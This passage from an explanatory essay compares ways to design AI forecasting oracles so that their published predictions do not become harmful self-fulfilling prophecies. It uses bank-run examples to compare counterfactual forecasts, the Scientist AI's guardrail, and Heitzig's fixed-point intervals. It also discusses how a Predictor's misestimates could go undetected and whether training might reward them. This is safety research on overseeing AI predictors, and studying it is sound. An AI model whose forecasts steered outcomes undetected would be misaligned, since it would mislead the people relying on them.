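But the editor wouldn't know in which direction. Another bank might have a baseline of 0.9 and the response 0.05 + 0.5p, perhaps because any published figure prompts a rescue. Its corrections are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and so on towards 0.1, so its interval is the same as the first bank's. Publishing the fixed point would raise the first bank's chance of failure and lower the second's.

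The interval can also mislead depositors about the current risk. Once the newspaper prints "0.1 to 0.9" for the first bank, the probability of a run is at least 0.5, because depositors' response to any number in the interval makes it at least that high. The value 0.1 is only the probability of a run had the newspaper printed no forecast. Values such as 0.3 are included only because an interval contains every number between its endpoints, and the probability of a run would not take those values however depositors read the forecast.

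The theorem does not cover self-defeating forecasts, but the same method works for them. In the traffic example, correcting the forecast moves it from the baseline of 0.8 to 0.32 and then to 0.61, which lies between the first two values. If drivers' reactions to an interval stay within the range of their reactions to the individual forecasts in it, the smallest self-consistent interval runs from 0.32 to 0.8. The honest forecast of 0.5 is more informative than that interval and does no harm in this example.

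### How the rules compare

The table applies the rules to two banks. One has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 and a baseline of 0.05. The other has a single fixed point at 0.9 and a baseline of 0.1. The guardrail threshold is a rise of 1 in the log-odds of a run. The ranges of risk are based on the assumption that reactions to an interval stay within the range of reactions to the individual forecasts within it.

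| Rule | Three fixed points: announcement | Risk of a run | One fixed point: announcement | Risk of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual forecast | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fixed point with least predicted harm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Same, with guardrail | 0.1 | 0.1 | None | 0.1 |
| Fixed point closest to even odds | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Smallest interval | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.09 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 |

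Only the guardrail keeps the second bank's risk at 0.1, and it does so by publishing nothing.

Each rule also leaves choices to someone other than the forecaster. With counterfactual forecasts, someone has to define the erasure and decide what readers see instead of the forecast. In the Scientist AI, someone has to write the Scaffold's criteria and specify the harmful event. Heitzig's rule needs no definition of harm, but someone has to choose the family of sets, decide between the smallest and the even-handed answer, and determine the baseline. For the bank with three fixed points, a baseline of 0.59 gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.59, while 0.61 gives 0.61 to 0.9, so an error of two percentage points in estimating the baseline can change the answer from hopeful to alarming.

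A fixed rule also doesn't help if the estimates it uses are wrong. Suppose the Predictor overstates the first bank's risk by six percentage points for every announcement below 0.65. The Scaffold would then miss the fixed points at 0.1 and 0.6 and find only the one at 0.9. Under Heitzig's rule, the interval would stretch from 0.05 to 0.9. No outcome would reveal the error, because the newspaper would never publish one of the lower figures. A guardrail with correct estimates of harm would still withhold the forecast of 0.9. Neither design rewards the Predictor for such an error, provided that, as Heitzig requires, training does not adjust the Predictor according to which answer the search selects, but the error would do just as much damage if it arose by accident.

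Counterfactual forecasts have an advantage here because the erased cases test exactly the quantity the oracle reports. This is also the only one of the three designs that has been tested in a training experiment, although that experiment used a tiny network and an invented market. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. LawZero acknowledges in *The Case for Scientist AI* that some of the proposal's assumptions still need empirical stress-testing, and Fornasiere and colleagues say they are evaluating the components one by one at increasing scales. Heitzig provides proofs and the calculated startup example but no trained system.

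Developers could test the Predictor's what-if estimates by publishing randomly chosen figures and recording what happens. Measuring the response to within five percentage points would take about 400 similar banks per figure, or 4,000 for ten figures. This would be easy with a simulated audience, but in a trial with real banks, most depositors would read a forecast that the newspaper knew was false.
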